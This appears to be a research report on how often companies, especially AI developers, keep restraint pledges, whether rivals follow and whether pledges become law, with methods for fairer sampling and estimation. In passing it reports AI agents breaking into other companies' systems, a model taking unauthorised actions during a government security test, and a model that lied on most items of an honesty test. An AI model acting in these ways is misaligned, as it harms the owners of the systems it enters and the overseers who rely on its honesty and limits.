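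Amazon extended its suspension indefinitely in 2021, and Microsoft has kept its restriction. IBM's record is disputed because in 2023 it won a British government contract for a biometrics system that included face matching. IBM replied that this was not the general-purpose technology it had given up. Congress has not passed the law Microsoft asked for. Some American cities and states have restricted police use, and the first did so before IBM acted. The EU's AI Act limits live facial recognition in public places.

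### Two refusals in 2026

#### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the department demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and it had not changed its position when the department's deadline passed on 27 February.

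In retaliation, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the deadline. It said its contract contained the same two limits, but critics doubted that the wording was as strong. The contract terms are only partly public, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's restraint spread to its main rival or whether that rival replaced Anthropic under weaker limits.

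The deadline fell three days after Anthropic published version 3.0 of its scaling policy. Some headlines connected the two, but they were separate decisions, since the policy deals with catastrophic risks, not military customers. In the same week, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause and accepted heavy losses to keep a second promise. It believed a pause would achieve nothing unless its rivals paused too, but it could keep the second promise by refusing, whatever they did.

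#### Mythos

Axios reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Anthropic did not release it to the public but gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

A week later OpenAI offered a model specialised in cybersecurity to vetted users only. Anthropic's restraint may have influenced this decision, although OpenAI had already begun to restrict access to such tools before Mythos. Sceptics thought that Anthropic's caution was also good marketing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the company filed for a stock market listing within two months, not long after investors had valued it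 at close to $1 trillion. Anthropic said at the outset that it hoped to make models of this class widely available eventually, so the restriction is better understood as a delay than a withdrawal.

### Pausing if others pause

By mid-2026 the leading developers mostly discussed restraint in conditional terms. On 4 June Anthropic said the world ought to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. According to Fortune, it supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, agreed to stop "under the same conditions". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI had argued the day before that such decisions belonged to democratic governments and not to "private companies acting alone". By late July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow down, and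 both companies had endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

A developer that says it would pause if the others did does not have to do anything until they agree. It can neither keep nor break this commitment before then, so the statement should not count as restraint. Such statements may still be useful. If every developer would pause provided that the others did, the remaining problems are verification and timing, which are easier to solve than a real conflict of interest. But a company that expects its rivals to refuse can make the same offer and appear responsible at no risk.

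On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

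Similar statements by competitors are not enough to win such a case, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs must point to facts suggesting an actual agreement. But a developer that offers to stop if its rivals stop is easier to accuse of inviting an agreement than one that stops regardless. The condition that protects a developer from its competitors therefore increases its legal risk, a problem the Brazilian soy traders also faced.

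#### Pauses that did happen

That summer, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into other companies' systems. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one, its model took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. An anonymous commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether the pauses were a success story for the letter. Since each company was responding to its own incidents, the pauses are weak evidence that either was following the other. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable slowdowns instead of "ad hoc decisions".

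In November Anthropic went further, without an incident to prompt it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay runs from November to January and is meant mainly to improve the company's security and its methods for making the model behave as intended. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

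Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the delay is the closest any leading developer has come to the kind of restraint that is useless according to the replacement argument. It also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's argument in February that stopping alone would help nobody, although six weeks is much less than an open-ended pause. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, so investors as well as rivals will now judge the cost.

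### How the episodes score

The table codes each episode as of early December 2026. It leaves out the conditional statements, because no one has met their conditions.

| Episode | Kept? | Spread? | Codified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | For over six years, then dropped | No | No |
| OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, 2019 | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Limits on facial recognition sales, 2020 | Mostly; IBM's record is disputed | Among three large firms, but not the specialist suppliers | In some places, partly before the pledges |
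| Anthropic's published framework, 2023 | Yes | Yes, with help from governments | Yes |
| Anthropic's level 3 safeguards, promised in 2023 | Yes, with a narrower security standard | In part | No |
| Anthropic's pause clause, 2023 | Weakened after 29 months | In part; the main rivals then weakened theirs | Only a softer form, in the EU's code |
| Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, 2026 | Yes at the deadline; too recent to judge whether it lasts | Disputed | Too recent |
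| Restricted release of Mythos, 2026 | Too recent | Perhaps; too recent to judge | Too recent |
| Training pauses after incidents, summer 2026 | Yes, for a few weeks | Unclear; each company had its own incident | Too recent |
| Anthropic's delay and release pause, November 2026 | Too recent | Too recent | Too recent |

Seven of the ten rows involve Anthropic. It may restrain itself more often than its competitors, but it also publicises its restraint more, and three of the seven come from a single policy.

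## How to build a fairer sample of restraint episodes

To build a fairer sample than these ten AI episodes, a researcher needs a rule for including cases that does not depend on how they ended or how much publicity they received. People who collect examples of restraint rarely have such a rule, because they start with the ones they can think of.

### A collection of resisted temptations

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research organisation AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back out of concern about harm to other people. AI Impacts wants to know when such concerns can outweigh large incentives, and so how fears about dangerous AI might affect its development. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then choose a promising one to study in depth.

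As of its last edit in October 2023, the list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, had three investigated cases: geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It also had 11 plausible but uninvestigated cases, including airships and human genetic engineering. AI Impacts estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century for geoengineering, and at a similar amount in total for the Covid-19 vaccine trials.

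AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from the three cases. Social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. A few scientists can have great influence early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Restraint can also reinforce itself. Critics oppose geoengineering experiments because nobody has shown that the technique is safe, which would require experiments.

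AI Impacts is mainly unsure who was really tempted. Earlier vaccines would have been enormously valuable to the world, but it is unclear how much of that value Pfizer or Moderna could have earned. None of the three is a clear case of one company holding back while its rivals were free to go ahead, because governments, ethics boards and scientists did much of the restraining.

The collection cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because it includes only technologies that people held back from. Its success rate would be 100 percent however many cases it had. It excludes in-vitro fertilisation, which went ahead despite strong moral opposition in the 1970s, but an estimate of how often such opposition works would need to count that case. The collection is better suited to testing claims about what restraint requires. For example, geoengineering counts against the idea that people hold back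 only after a disaster, since there has been no geoengineering disaster.

Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has a longer list of about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that even a long list may understate restraint, because an unbuilt technology is likely to end up as an obscure footnote. One of his examples gives a real proportion. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, and the list includes programmes regardless of how they ended. However, the proportion depends on what counts as "considered" and concerns states, not companies.

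Other groups collect failures, such as The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and logs changes to their safety policies and violations of them in Watchtower. Gallagher uses this log in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* to argue that companies don't hold to their commitments when these conflict with releasing a model. The log is good evidence that this happens, but it doesn't record promises that companies quietly keep. Merging it with AI Impacts' collection would not produce a fair sample either, because the resulting rate of restraint would depend on how hard each group had looked for cases.

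### Entering pledges when companies make them

The remedy is a cohort study that enters each pledge when the company announces it. Political scientists have done this with election promises. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017) covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. The researchers took the pledges from the parties' published programmes, so forgotten promises were as likely to be included as famous ones.

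In a draft with slightly fewer pledges, Thomson, Royed and colleagues found that parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled 59 percent of their pledges. Yet in 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that politicians try to keep their election promises. A fuller count can therefore show that a popular impression is either too pessimistic or too optimistic.

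Each row should record one company, one pledge and one date, so Anthropic's 2023 policy would need several rows. If three companies make the same promise in the same week, as IBM, Amazon and Microsoft nearly did with facial recognition, they get three rows, but the analysis should treat them as a cluster because one event may have prompted all three.

Only the first company in an industry to make a given pledge should count towards the rate at which restraint spreads. When rivals follow a company's pledge, their promises also qualify for the list, and checking whether each of those spread too would count one success several times. Mars would be left out of the calculation because its rivals made their promises first.

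#### Where to look

Researchers can find pledges in press-release archives, trade journals, regulatory filings and old copies of company websites. Climate disclosure surveys already list many climate pledges. For other kinds, a researcher could pick random weeks from, say, 2000 to 2015 and read everything a trade journal published in them. This is slower than searching for "landmark pledge", but that search would mostly return pledges somebody already considered important.

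Archived web pages help researchers follow a pledge as well as find it. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026) reports that internet platforms often change their policies with little or no direct notice to users. A researcher who relies on current pages and announcements can therefore miss both the earlier promise and the change to it.

Each source has gaps. Large companies issue more press releases, and trade journals may ignore firms that do not advertise in them. These gaps affect which companies are on the list, but a researcher can describe them, and they are less harmful than a gap that depends on whether the pledge later succeeded.

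#### Fixing the outcomes in advance

The researcher should decide, before looking up how any case ended, what outcomes are possible, what evidence each one requires and how long the follow-up will be, and write these down. The Amazon soy pact was in force ten years after it began but had no listed members after twenty. Volvo's type of seat belt was not yet in general use in American cars after ten years but was standard after twenty. A researcher free to choose the follow-up period for each case could count both as successes or both as failures.

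A company can also break a promise without changing its wording. Gallagher reports that xAI's 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, with that limit still in place, xAI released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A spreadsheet therefore needs one column for what happened to the text and another for what the company did.

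Two people should code every case without seeing each other's answers. Thomson and colleagues had nine researchers pick out the pledges in a Canadian party's 2008 programme, and pairs of them agreed on 74 percent. When seven researchers judged whether 40 pledges had been fulfilled, pairs agreed 93 percent of the time. The gap suggests that identifying a pledge is harder than deciding whether someone kept it, but the two figures are not quite comparable. The 74 percent leaves out cases where both researchers agreed that a statement was not a pledge. The researchers who reached 93 percent had all received the same file of evidence, so that figure doesn't show whether they would have found the same evidence themselves. Coders of corporate pledges should gather at least some of the evidence separately, because disputes over whether a company kept its pledge are often entirely about a missing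 progress report.

The sample also has to be large enough to answer the question. If a researcher follows 60 pledges and none of them spreads, the true rate of spread could still be as high as 5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That result would rule out a rate of one in two but not a rate of one in fifty.

### Estimating what both lists missed

Even a careful search misses some pledges. Researchers can estimate how many by comparing two lists, using a method that ecologists developed to count wild animals. The Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News* describes a proposal by Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan to apply the method to events that news reports miss.

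Suppose one researcher finds 40 pledges in trade journals, another finds 30 in archived web pages, and 12 pledges are on both lists. Together they have found 58 different pledges (40 + 30 − 12). The second list includes 12 of the 40 pledges on the first, or 30 percent. If it also includes 30 percent of all pledges, then its 30 entries are 30 percent of 100. The general formula is:

estimated total = first list × second list / number on both = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

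The researchers have therefore missed an estimated 42 pledges. This figure is rough because it depends heavily on the overlap between the lists. With 9 pledges on both lists, the estimated total would be 133, and with 15 it would be 80. If the researchers describe the same pledge differently and fail to match the two entries, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.

#### Why famous cases make the estimate too low

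The formula assumes that a pledge on the first list is no more likely than any other pledge to be on the second. Famous pledges violate this assumption, because almost any search will find them. They increase the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are.

The table divides the same 58 pledges into those by well-known companies and those by others, and applies the formula to each group.

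| Pledges by | First list | Second list | On both | Found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known companies | 12 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 15 |
| Other companies | 28 | 20 | 4 | 44 | 140 |
| Both groups | 40 | 30 | 12 | 58 | 155 |

The two lists include nearly all the pledges by well-known companies but less than a third of those by other companies. Estimating the number of pledges separately for each group raises the total estimate from 100 to 155.

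Researchers could also divide the pledges by outcome, which would let them measure the visibility ratio instead of guessing it. If the first row were successes and the second failures, the success rate would be 24 percent among the pledges found (14 of 58) but about 10 percent among all pledges (15 of 155).

Dividing the cases helps only if the researcher knows what makes some of them easier to find. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) examines an official estimate of killings by American police over eight years. Of the 5,324 deaths recorded, 1,681 were on both lists, 1,939 were only on the first and 1,704 were only on the second. The government's statisticians divided the deaths into groups and estimated a true total of 7,427. Without the groups, the formula gives about 7,290, so dividing the deaths made little difference.

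Lum and Ball suspected that both lists were still more likely to include deaths that had attracted attention. For one of the lists, 26 states had found cases only through the news media. To correct for this, they used records of killings in Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, where having three or more lists let them estimate how strongly any two were linked. In all five countries, most pairs of lists shared more names than chance would explain. Assuming similar links in the United States raised the estimate to about 10,000 deaths, which would mean the two lists had missed nearly half of them rather than 28 percent.

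People who study corporate pledges have no such earlier studies to draw on, so they should compile a third list if they can. Otherwise, the two-list estimate is best treated as a minimum, because Lum and Ball report that in practice most lists overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. Lists can also overlap too little, for example if one covers American companies and the other mainly European ones, and then the estimate is too high.

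The formula would at best estimate how many technologies people have resisted, leaving out those they failed to resist, if it were applied to the AI Impacts and Maas collections, which both include Excalibur, an American missile-defence project.

### Pledges that are not yet due

If a sample includes recent pledges, the outcomes of many will still be unknown. Leaving these pledges out wastes information, since a pledge that has lasted four years is evidence about how long pledges last. Counting them as kept is too generous, because some may later be broken. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, counts each pledge for as long as it has been observed.

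Suppose a researcher wants to know how many pledges companies drop within five years, and has ten to study.

| Year after the pledge | In force at the start | Dropped | Codified | Too recent to follow further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Companies are known to have dropped three of the ten pledges, or 30 percent. But two pledges are only four years old and have not yet been through their fifth year. Of the two older pledges that have, companies dropped one in that year. If they drop the recent pledges at the same rate, they will have dropped two of the four that were in force after year 3. Adding the two dropped in year 2 gives four out of ten, or 40 percent.

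The four codified pledges need different treatment. Once a restraint is law, the company is no longer free to drop it, so being codified and being dropped are competing endings. Researchers often misuse the Kaplan–Meier method, the most common form of survival analysis, by treating the codified pledges as merely unobserved after year 3. This assumes that half of them would also be dropped in year 5. The estimated share dropped is then 60 percent, made up of the two dropped earlier and four of the eight that survived year 2. The correct calculation gives 40 percent dropped, 40 percent codified and 20 percent still in force.

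The error can be large in real data too. In *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock followed 156,245 Danish patients with blood clots in their veins for up to ten years. The estimated risk of a heart attack, stroke or death from heart disease was 30.7 percent when they treated patients who died of other causes as unobserved from then on, and 23.5 percent when they counted those deaths as a competing outcome.

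But legislators can still codify a restraint after a company drops its pledge. Mars weakened its promise about artificial colours, and West Virginia later passed a ban. Sørensen and colleagues call such one-sided cases "semi-competing" risks. A researcher measuring how often companies drop pledges should stop following a pledge when it becomes law. A researcher measuring how often restraint becomes law should keep following it after the company drops the pledge, and record whether the company still supported the restraint when the law passed.

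Survival analysis also assumes that the pledges nobody can follow further would have fared like the others. This is reasonable if they are just newer, but not if the hardest pledges have the latest deadlines, as with cage-free eggs. A researcher should therefore compare pledges with similar deadlines and costs before pooling them. The assumption is even less reasonable when a company stops reporting. Silence may be a sign of failure, so the researcher should count "disappeared" as a separate outcome. If a promise is on an archived page from March but not on the one from September, the analysis can use the interval between them instead of an invented date.

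### Judgement calls

**Vague pledges.** Thomson and colleagues counted a statement as a pledge only if evidence could show whether the party had carried it out. "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" did not qualify. A similar rule for companies would make the coding more reliable, but it would let a company avoid being counted by making only vague promises. The researcher should therefore report how many promises the rule excluded and which companies made them.

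Promises to go on as before should be counted separately because they are easier to keep. The governing parties at least partly fulfilled 89 percent of their pledges to keep things as they were, compared with 56 percent of their other pledges. Microsoft's promise not to sell facial recognition to the police belongs in the easier group, since the company said it had not been doing so.

A company that quietly decides against a product issues no press release, so the decision is hard to find. Some of these decisions come out years later in court documents or interviews, but usually because someone has a reason to tell the story. Anthropic's delay of the first Claude is public knowledge partly because its chief executive talked about it. Such cases belong in a separate file, and the success rate should be described as the rate for announced restraint. Omitting quiet restraint matters more when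 studying how long restraint lasts, because companies that weren't seeking publicity may well hold back for longer. It matters less when studying whether rivals follow, because they can hardly follow an example they have not heard of.

A sample can also include episodes that were not restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as likely an explanation. A company that abandons a product because it does not work is not exercising restraint, since it gives up nothing.

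When a company replaces a pledge with a stricter one, the sample should list the two separately and keep the original's deadline. The researcher can code the original as continuing if fulfilling the new pledge would also fulfil the old one by the old date. H&M's newer deforestation pledge fails this test because its deadline is later, but it is also broader, so it would be unfair to call the change simply a weakening. It is best to publish two success rates, one that counts such cases as continuing and one that does not.

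**Weighting by cost or market share.** If nine companies with 1 percent of the market each keep a pledge and one with 40 percent drops it, the success rate is 90 percent by number of companies but 18 percent by market share (9 of the 49 percentage points they hold together). The first figure is more useful for predicting whether a company will keep its pledge, and the second for judging how much the pledges changed the market.

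If large companies' pledges are easier to find, missing cases will distort a rate weighted by market share less than a simple count. Zens and Sigman (2026) describe a similar effect in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, which compared four types of source, including news media and official bodies, to estimate how many deaths at sea are missing from the records. They concluded that the records included 60 to 71 percent of fatal incidents but 66 to 85 percent of the deaths, because larger incidents were more likely to be reported.

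It is better to group pledges by cost than to weight them by it. A company considering an expensive sacrifice wants to know how other expensive sacrifices turned out, and an average dominated by cheap ones would obscure that. Researchers should measure both cost and market share at the time of the announcement, because the outcome can change them. For example, a researcher who used Smith & Wesson's value a year after its agreement would have greatly understated the company's size and the importance of its promise.

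## What base rate the evidence implies for AI developers' commitments

No study has measured how often one company's restraint spreads to its rivals, so any rate for AI developers must be a range based on stated assumptions. There is better evidence on whether companies keep their pledges, because several groups have counted how many were kept. The differences between their results help predict which AI commitments will last.

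### How often companies keep their pledges

The table lists measured rates from highest to lowest. A single promise or industry can have its own row because Wang and colleagues scored each part of the White House commitments separately, and Jiang and colleagues broke down the outcomes of emissions targets by industry.

| Pledge | Burden on the company | What counts as keeping it | Who checks | Kept |
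|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing safety information (White House) | Almost none | Membership | Wang and colleagues | 100% |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2024 | Moderate, often in easier markets | One change | Campaign groups | 93% |
| Emissions targets for 2020, health care companies | Lower than average | One number | Mostly the companies | 71% |
| Emissions targets for 2020, all companies | An average cut of 24% | One number | Mostly the companies | 61% |
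| Publish a frontier safety framework (Seoul) | Staff time | A published document | METR | 60% |
| Emissions targets for 2020, materials companies | Higher than average | One number | Mostly the companies | 51% |
| Cage-free eggs, due in 2025 | Higher, often in harder markets | One change | Campaign groups | Perhaps 20–35% |
| Share non-public safety information with government (White House) | Officials see inside the company's work | Open to interpretation | Wang and colleagues | 13% |
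| Better Chicken Commitment, due by 2025 | Chicken costs 6–22% more to produce | Five requirements at once | Campaign groups | 6% |

Promises that required less of companies were easier to keep, which explains much of this order. The same 16 companies made both White House promises in the table. All 16 got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Others may have shared information without announcing it, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

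The effect of cost is smaller among the emissions targets. Health care companies met 42 of 59 targets and materials companies met 62 of 121, a difference of 20 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies with more ambitious targets were no more likely to fail. The percentage a company promises to cut may be a poor measure of difficulty, since the same cut could be easy for a hospital supplier and very hard for a cement maker.

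Unclear wording can lower the measured rate of kept promises even when a promise is easy to keep. The White House signatories promised to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. Auditors looked for evidence that each team had enough resources or the authority to act, and gave credit only to Google and Inflection. But the promise set no standard for what would be sufficient.

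Outside monitoring seems to matter less than how costly or clear a pledge is. Campaigners track the egg and chicken pledges in much the same way, yet companies have kept nearly all the older egg pledges and hardly any of the chicken ones. In the climate study, companies with above-average press coverage of their emissions met about 64 percent of their targets, compared with 58 percent for the rest.

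#### Cheap and costly AI commitments

Based on the Seoul count, a promise to publish a safety framework belongs near the middle of the table. The rate is probably higher for leading developers. All six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, at the end of 2024 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) have published frameworks, three of them before the summit. Six of the other 14 Seoul signatories have published one. The same six Forum members had the highest scores in the White House audit.

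This rate covers whether developers published a framework, not whether they followed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of compliance are still limited, partly because no standard audit exists.

A promise to stop training or withhold a model when it becomes dangerous is more like the pledges at the bottom of the table. The closest match is the Better Chicken Commitment. Many British companies balked at changing breeds, the expensive part of that pledge, and the leading AI developers likewise weakened the clauses that could have required them to pause. The bottom three rows suggest that companies keep somewhere between 6 and 35 percent of such promises. Even that range may be too high, since none of those three promises required giving up a product.

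The length and timing of a delay also affect whether a company sticks to it. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was delaying its next model by at least six weeks, it already knew roughly what the delay would cost. A company that promises to stop at some future danger level does so while stopping is a distant possibility, and must keep the promise when stopping may be most expensive. The low rates apply to these conditional promises. An announced delay of fixed length is much more likely to last until its end date.

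### How often rivals follow

An estimate of how often restraint spreads has to start from the remembered cases and correct for the failures that people forget. If restraint spread in eight of ten remembered cases, the odds of success in the record are 4 to 1, and dividing them by the visibility ratio gives the true odds. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with half of the successes removed, for reasons explained below.

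| Visibility ratio | True rate if 8 of 10 remembered cases spread | True rate if 4 of the 8 successes don't belong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 40% |
| 10 | 29% | 17% |
| 30 | 12% | 6% |

The ratio of 10 comes from a study of news coverage of climate targets, and the ratio of 3 comes from an earlier version of that study. Nobody has measured the ratio for restraint that spreads through an industry. It could be well above 10, because a changed industry attracts more notice than a met target. The ratio of 30 is a guess at how high it might be.

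The ratio may be lower than 3 for AI developers' pledges, because journalists and campaigners watch these companies closely. Google's return to weapons work and Anthropic's retreat from its pause clause both made headlines. But most of the success stories people cite come from older industries, where a failed pledge could go unnoticed.

The starting figure of 80 percent is also an assumption, and it is probably too high. Several famous successes don't show that rivals copied a costly restraint. Volvo gave away a design, the soy traders acted together, and the tuna companies made their promises on the same day under the same boycott. If half of the eight successes are like these, removing them leaves four successes and two failures, which halves the odds and gives the rates in the last column.

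The range of 6 to 57 percent is too wide to settle the argument about replacement, but it excludes some positions. Rivals usually follow only if we assume the lowest ratio and accept an uncritical list of successes. A rate of one in fifty would require a ratio of about 100 with the cleaned-up list, or about 200 with the original one.

The rate for a practice that requires little sacrifice probably belongs near the top of this range, and the rate for a large sacrifice near the bottom. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in publishing a framework, though governments had asked most of them to. When Google gave up weapons work and CVS gave up tobacco, their main competitors stayed in those businesses. For a developer considering an open-ended pause, 6 to 17 percent is a more reasonable starting point than 57 percent. This is a judgement about which rows of the table apply, because there are too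 few remembered cases to group by size of sacrifice and correct each group separately.

### How often restraint becomes law

Legislators can adopt a practice that its first adopter has abandoned, so multiplying the rates for the three tests doesn't give the chance that a restraint becomes law. If companies keep 40 percent of their pledges, rivals copy 20 percent and legislators codify 16 percent, the product is about 1 percent. That is the chance that one pledge passes all three tests, provided the three outcomes are unrelated.

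Suppose companies make 100 pledges and keep 40. Legislators later codify 10 of the 40 that companies kept and 6 of the 60 that they didn't. They have then codified 16 percent of the pledges, and more than a third of the new laws cover restraints that the company had given up. Anyone who assumed that only kept pledges could become law would miss those six.

Frontier safety frameworks show how a law can become independent of the company that inspired it. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic now publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. The company can therefore revise its voluntary policy without changing what the law requires. The pause clause lacked this protection because no legislature had made it compulsory in its original form.

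Governments can also impose restraint that no company has volunteered. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its public release. A count that starts from companies' pledges would omit such episodes.

No cohort study has followed corporate pledges to see how many became law, so there is no measured base rate to adjust for AI. The cases suggest only that legislators are more willing to require documents and testing than to make a company stop.

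### Which past cases are comparable

All these estimates assume that AI developers behave enough like egg buyers and chemical companies for the comparison to be useful. Forecasting researchers have tested this way of reasoning, which they call the outside view. It means looking at how similar cases turned out before considering what is special about the present one.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed a procedure in 1979 for combining a base rate with judgement about a particular case. The forecaster chooses a reference class, finds the range of outcomes in it, makes a separate forecast from the details of the case, and then moves that forecast towards the average of the class. The less predictable such outcomes are, the further the forecast should move. For example, suppose restraint spreads in 17 percent of comparable cases, but an executive who knows the rival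 companies puts the chance that they will follow at 60 percent. If such judgements have had a correlation of 0.3 with outcomes, the corrected forecast is 17 + 0.3 × (60 − 17), or about 30 percent.

Several studies suggest that reference classes improve forecasts. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that private-equity investors made better forecasts when they used a whole class of comparable cases than when they used a few analogies they knew well. An executive who thinks of Volvo is using one of these familiar analogies.

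Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, used software to analyse the reasons people gave for their predictions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. People who referred more often to comparable cases were more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 in one set of tournament data and 0.32 in another. These correlations are modest and don't prove that making comparisons improved accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues also accept that insight into an unusual decision-maker will sometimes predict better than a crude reference class of dissimilar cases.

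Even informal comparisons with similar cases can improve forecasts. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32 percent of the time. Forecasts that an administrator derived from the experts' own lists of similar cases were right 46 percent of the time. The figure rose to 60 percent for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience with the closest one.

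Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, object that when forecasters choose the similar cases themselves, they tend to choose those that come easily to mind, the same problem that makes success stories misleading. Theising and colleagues instead tested mechanical rules for choosing similar companies, using data on 21,808 American companies from 1950 to 2019. The common practice of grouping companies by industry gave the worst forecasts of sales growth over one, three and five years, but did better over ten. Grouping by past changes in profit margins usually worked best.

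Sales growth is very different from corporate promises, but the result is a reason to be wary of the most obvious reference class, which for an AI pledge is other pledges by technology companies. Pledges that were equally expensive to keep may predict better, even if most of them are about chickens rather than technology.

Matching on several features at once may leave too few cases in the reference class to be informative, as *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) explains. *Multitudinous outside views*, a blog post by a forecaster with a strong tournament record, illustrates this with the life expectancy of Kim Jong Un. His reference class could be North Korean men his age, his own family, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Muammar Gaddafi died after giving up his weapons programme. The last class is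 the most relevant, but Kim is its only member. The post recommends consulting several classes instead of searching for the correct one.

#### What is different about AI

The leading AI developers are few and watch each other closely, which should make restraint more likely to last or spread. But having few rivals helps only if there are very few. If each of three rivals has a 70 percent chance of following, independently of the others, the chance that all three follow is 34 percent. The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies, so each has eight rivals, and the chance that all eight follow is 6 percent.

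Public attention and the prospect of regulation should also help, at least with commitments that are easy to keep. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It also found that these sometimes lacked numerical limits or independent audits. Regulation seems to have improved the documents more than it has strengthened the promises to stop.

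Other features of the AI industry make restraint harder. CVS and 3M each gave up about 2 percent of their sales, whereas an AI developer that pauses for long could lose its place among the leaders. The technology also changes much faster than the conditions in which hens live. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's scaling policy in less than three years. A company that rewrites its policy that often has many chances to soften a promise before it comes due. Antitrust law is another obstacle, mainly for companies that want to promise restraint only if their rivals do the same.

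The helpful features mostly affect commitments that are cheap and easy to see, and the harmful ones mostly affect expensive commitments. If so, the gap between how often cheap and expensive commitments are kept should be at least as wide in AI as in the table of kept pledges. Using one average for all AI commitments would then be a worse mistake than comparing AI with a slightly unsuitable industry.

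### Objections to using a base rate

One objection is that AI pledges are not independent of each other, so a base rate that counts each company separately may mislead. Companies do abandon pledges in groups. *KFC, Nando's and other chains withdraw from UK chicken welfare pledge* (Ellichipuram, 2026) reports that in February 2026 eight businesses that control or franchise 18 restaurant chains, including KFC, left the Better Chicken Commitment in Britain for an industry scheme that allows fast-growing breeds. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

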